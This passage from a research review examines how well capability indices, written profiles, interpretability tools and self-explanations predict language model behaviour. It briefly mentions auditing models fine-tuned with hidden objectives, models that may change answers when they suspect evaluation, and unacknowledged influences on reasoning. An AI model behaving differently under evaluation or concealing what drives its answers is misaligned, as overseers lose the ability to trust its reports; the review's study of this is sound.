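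The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis, the most common method, treats all variance as shared between benchmarks, so errors specific to one benchmark can affect the estimate of capability. Factor analysis models those errors separately.

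How much a single number explains also depends on which models are compared. Suppose that across models from several years, general ability contributes a variance of 9 to a benchmark's scores and everything else contributes 1. General ability then explains 90% of the variance. Among models released in the same month, it might contribute a variance of only 1, and if everything else still contributed 1, it would explain 50%. Epoch AI attributes some of the high correlations between benchmarks to this kind of spread, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

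Zhu tried to measure this effect. Release date explained about half the variance in models' positions on the main dimension (R² of 0.505). Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero. For a buyer choosing between current models, an index is therefore probably less informative than the headline percentages suggest, though it is unclear by how much.

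Zhu also tested prediction by hiding one benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, using three factors instead of the average reduces the typical error only from 7.1 points to 6.5. The improvement also depended on using linear predictors. With tree-based predictors, which were less accurate on these benchmarks, the average did better than the three factors.

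In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, the errors that remained after fitting one dimension were about three times the typical measurement error, too large to be noise alone. Because they were spread over many small dimensions, adding a second number to the profile would recover little of what was lost.

Epoch AI found a borderline second dimension, on which models scored highly if they were good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The models at both ends of this dimension date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may have changed since.

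Capability indices also leave out how models judge things. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same texts on several qualities. A single consensus dimension explained 85% of the variation for sentiment but only 60% on average across all the qualities, so a model's scores often could not be inferred from the other models' scores.

### Writing a profile in words

A written profile can describe particular strengths and weaknesses. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write profiles that each covered one topic, such as high-school physics. Its physics profile of Llama 3 70B describes a solid understanding of Newton's laws, but also mistakes in identifying the pairs of forces in the third law.

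The writer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked from 40 questions and the model's answers. It read eight answers at a time and drafted a summary of each batch. If the new draft and the existing profile were too long together, it merged them. Otherwise, it joined them as they were. After five rounds, the profile had about ten entries. Profiles written from all 40 answers at once tended to be too general and miss finer points.

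Yang and colleagues tested whether the profiles were specific enough to tell models apart. They gave Llama 3.1 405B the profiles of two models and both models' answers to three new questions, and asked it to match each set of answers to a profile. Random guessing would succeed half the time. The test covered nine models, with 8,640 trials per topic.

They compared the profiles with two simpler summaries. One was a handful of sample answers from each model. The other was each model's overall score, used with a rule that assigned the better set of quiz answers to the higher-scoring model.

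| Topic | Written profile | Sample answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High-school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High-school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Machine learning | 66% | 63% | 65% |
| Accepting harmful changes to its goals | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preferring immediate reward | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Chinese grammar | 78% | 82% | not given |

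On academic topics, including three that the table omits, the profile was at most three percentage points better than the overall score. Apparently, the guesser mostly learned from the profile how good each model was, which the score also conveys. The comparison slightly favours the score, because the rule was given the correct quiz answers, while the guesser had to work them out.

On the two safety topics, where models differ in what they choose and not just in how often they are right, the profiles were much more informative than scores. Sample answers did even better, partly because models have recognisable phrases. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased the academic answers and reduced the safety answers to the chosen option, the profiles gave the best results. A model's phrasing is useful for identifying it but can be discarded when predicting what it will decide.

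The result also depended heavily on the decoder. In a smaller experiment on four academic topics, Llama 3.1 405B correctly matched profiles to answers 70% to 84% of the time. With the same kind of profile, Llama 3 8B was correct 43% to 49% of the time, no better than chance.

### Ratings from profiles and from answers

Yang and colleagues measured what they call faithfulness by comparing two sets of Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. After each comparison, a model's rating R becomes

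R′ = R + 32 (S − E), with E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400)).

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the expected result. All models start at 1,200, so the winner of the first match gains 16 points and the loser loses 16.

The faithfulness score is the R² between two sets of ratings, computed over 17 models for the academic topics. For the first set, a judge model read two profiles and chose the better model. For the second, a model won whenever it answered a question correctly and its opponent did not. Answers on Chinese grammar are open-ended, so a judge compared them instead.

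Ratings from the profiles matched ratings from the answers more closely than two alternatives did. One was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies to their own prompts. Arena ratings reflect general ability, so they may not show when a model is unusually good or bad at one subject. For the other, the judge compared small samples of answers. These ratings varied with the sample. Averaging ten sets reduced the noise, but the averages still matched the ratings from the answers less closely than the profile ratings did.

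This is useful evidence that the profiles convey a model's overall level in a subject, but the test doesn't check whether their individual claims are true. For example, if a profile correctly describes a model as strong in algebra and weak in geometry, swapping the two subjects would make both claims false, but a judge might still rank the model in the same place.

Eighteen volunteers gave 230 sets of ratings to excerpts from the profiles, and average scores for relevance, informativeness and clarity were all above 4 out of 5. A language model had selected each excerpt as relevant to one question, and the volunteers could see the profiled model's answer to that question. Their ratings therefore show that the excerpts seemed apt once the answer was known, but not that anyone could have predicted the answer from the full profile.

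In one example, Llama 3 8B had to count the ways to choose three cards of different suits from a pack of 52. It answered 1,716 instead of 8,788 because it left out the choices of suit. Its profile mentioned trouble with combinatorics, so a reader could have predicted that it would make a mistake, but not which one.

These experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Stronger writers and guessers would probably make better use of a profile. But Yang and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy were harder to tell apart, so profiles of closely matched models may need to be more detailed.

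### Predicting the effect of an edit

A more demanding test is whether a summary helps a reader predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Chen and colleagues proposed this standard, called counterfactual simulatability, in 2023. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to thousands of behaviours that arose in ordinary use.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names evidently caused the error.

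Further edits refined the explanation. When the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. Replacing only one of the original names reduced it to 7–17%, so the error depended mainly on the two names appearing together. Adding a comment that explained what each parameter really did left the rate at 73%. Someone who had read only "Gemma is careless with random-number functions" would not have predicted any of these results.

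To find such cases, Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviours and tested possible causes by editing the prompt, usually with 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour. A separate judge checked how well the experiments supported each explanation. The explanations could still be partly wrong, so the researchers used only the measured effects of the edits as correct answers.

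Each test item is a claim that an edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers discarded cases in between. This gap makes chance variation in the responses less likely to cause a wrong label. With 30 responses to each version and a true rate of 50%, the difference between two measured rates has a standard deviation of about 13 points. The false claims were also plausible, since each came from an idea Claude had thought worth testing.

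For Gemma, 1,294 claims remained after the researchers filtered out those with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that did not recur. The main findings held without these filters.

### What activation-based tools added

In the main experiment, the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and the claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had nothing else. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle (which answers questions about activations), a natural language autoencoder (NLA), or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with described features. The predictor could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment.

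The table shows the chance that a predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target model, with and without written reasoning. Varying the number of tool calls and tokens made no difference, and neither did having another model optimise the prompts overnight.

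The tools did affect the predictors' verdicts. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of these changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so its overall accuracy was about the same.

A likely reason is that the texts almost never linked a cause to its effect. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims where the edit changed Gemma's behaviour. At least one NLA text that the predictor read stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only three of these claims (0.6%). Searching the texts for every token raised this to 1.2%, so choosing better tokens would not have helped much. The texts usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but separately.

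Weaker hints were more common. A judge found at least one for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by 0.001, so they apparently repeated what a careful reader could already infer from the transcript.

Two cases show how a link missing from the NLA texts could help or mislead Opus. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot write text. The NLA texts did not mention the difference between models that can write and models that cannot, so Opus correctly inferred that reminding Gemma of the need for written replies would not change the recommendation. In the second, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA texts described listing famous streamers,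 so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

These results seem to conflict with the hidden-objective audit, where an NLA helped agents find the cause of a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to have a quirk leaves unusual content in its activations, which stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, so an auditor has to work out which of many visible features mattered.

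They also question how much NLAs contributed to four published investigations, including the one into replies in the wrong language. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This shows that a tool's contribution is hard to judge without a baseline. The NLA may still have been useful, since researchers had to decide which guess was right.

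The experiment does not show whether the activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it. It also covers only causes that a prompt edit can test. Researchers most want help with questions that prompt edits can't test, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being evaluated changed its answer.

### A model's account of its own behaviour

A short profile could also come from the model itself. Karvonen and colleagues asked models to explain their behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models to help them predict it. Ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. After training on the results of the investigations, the models gave more specific explanations, which helped weak reader models but made strong ones less accurate. The strong readers could already predict well from the transcript, and the new explanations were often confident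 and wrong.

Training models to answer yes or no to individual claims worked better. Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score on claims about their own behaviour. But Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each learned to predict the other about as well as the other learned to predict itself. The models had probably learned patterns in the behaviour that any observer could learn, so the experiment provides no evidence that they consulted their internal states.

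A model's response may also fail to mention something that influenced it. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave two models accounts of ethical disputes, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a search found open acknowledgement of it in only 113 of 500 responses. A Gemma model's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, and the search found four acknowledgements. A profile based on the reasons these models gave would largely miss the effect.

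Im and colleagues then trained a small network to edit the activations so that the model would behave as if the suggestion had been added or removed. When they trained the network to match the model's outputs, it recovered 47.8% of the difference in the DeepSeek model's next-token probabilities. When they trained it to match the activations instead, it recovered only 20.4%, although the edited activations were closer to the target. Unlike the tools above, this method changes the model's activations, so it can test whether a suspected influence affects the output.

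### Prompts outside the sample

A profile can be accurate on the prompts it was based on and fail on others, because several rules may fit the same sample. Suppose someone had profiled Gemma using only programs whose random-number functions had parameters called "max" and "min". The profile might state that Gemma gives the wrong range for such functions, and it would be right about 87% of the time. On the same functions with parameters called "a" and "b", it would be wrong about 97% of the time. Collecting more programs with the original names would make the 87% figure more precise without revealing that the profile fails on other names.

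A small sample can also miss rare cases of the kinds of behaviour it covers. Each of the written profiles described above was based on a sample of 40. If a model behaves oddly on 5% of prompts, a sample of that size has a 13% chance of containing no example.

Friedman and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with simplified versions of neural networks in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on tasks such as matching parentheses, then simplified the models' internal states with methods such as clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input, but less well on inputs with new structure.

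More recent work on explanations has found similar gaps. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 points on general benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues also report a null result of their own for tools that had worked on fine-tuned quirks.

How well a capability index predicts performance on an untested task depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, in which case a high index is good evidence about an untested task. Or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at the same time, in which case scores would still rise together, but a high index would be weak evidence about a task that no developer had worked on. The Claudiness dimension is weak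 evidence for the second possibility, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers can also tune models to particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI says may inflate the index for some models.

To find out how well a summary predicts a model's behaviour, researchers need to test it on kinds of prompt that weren't used to make it. Yang and colleagues used new questions, but from the same topics. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time but left similar ones in place, and notes that hiding all four work-related benchmarks together would have been a sharper test. Karvonen and colleagues went further, training their yes-or-no predictors mostly on ordinary conversations and then testing them on simulated safety audits and on questions with planted hints. The predictors improved substantially in both settings, so what they had learned carried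 over to some new kinds of prompt. The open-ended explanations, which a person could read, carried over less reliably. On the planted hints, they improved for the larger model but not for the smaller one.
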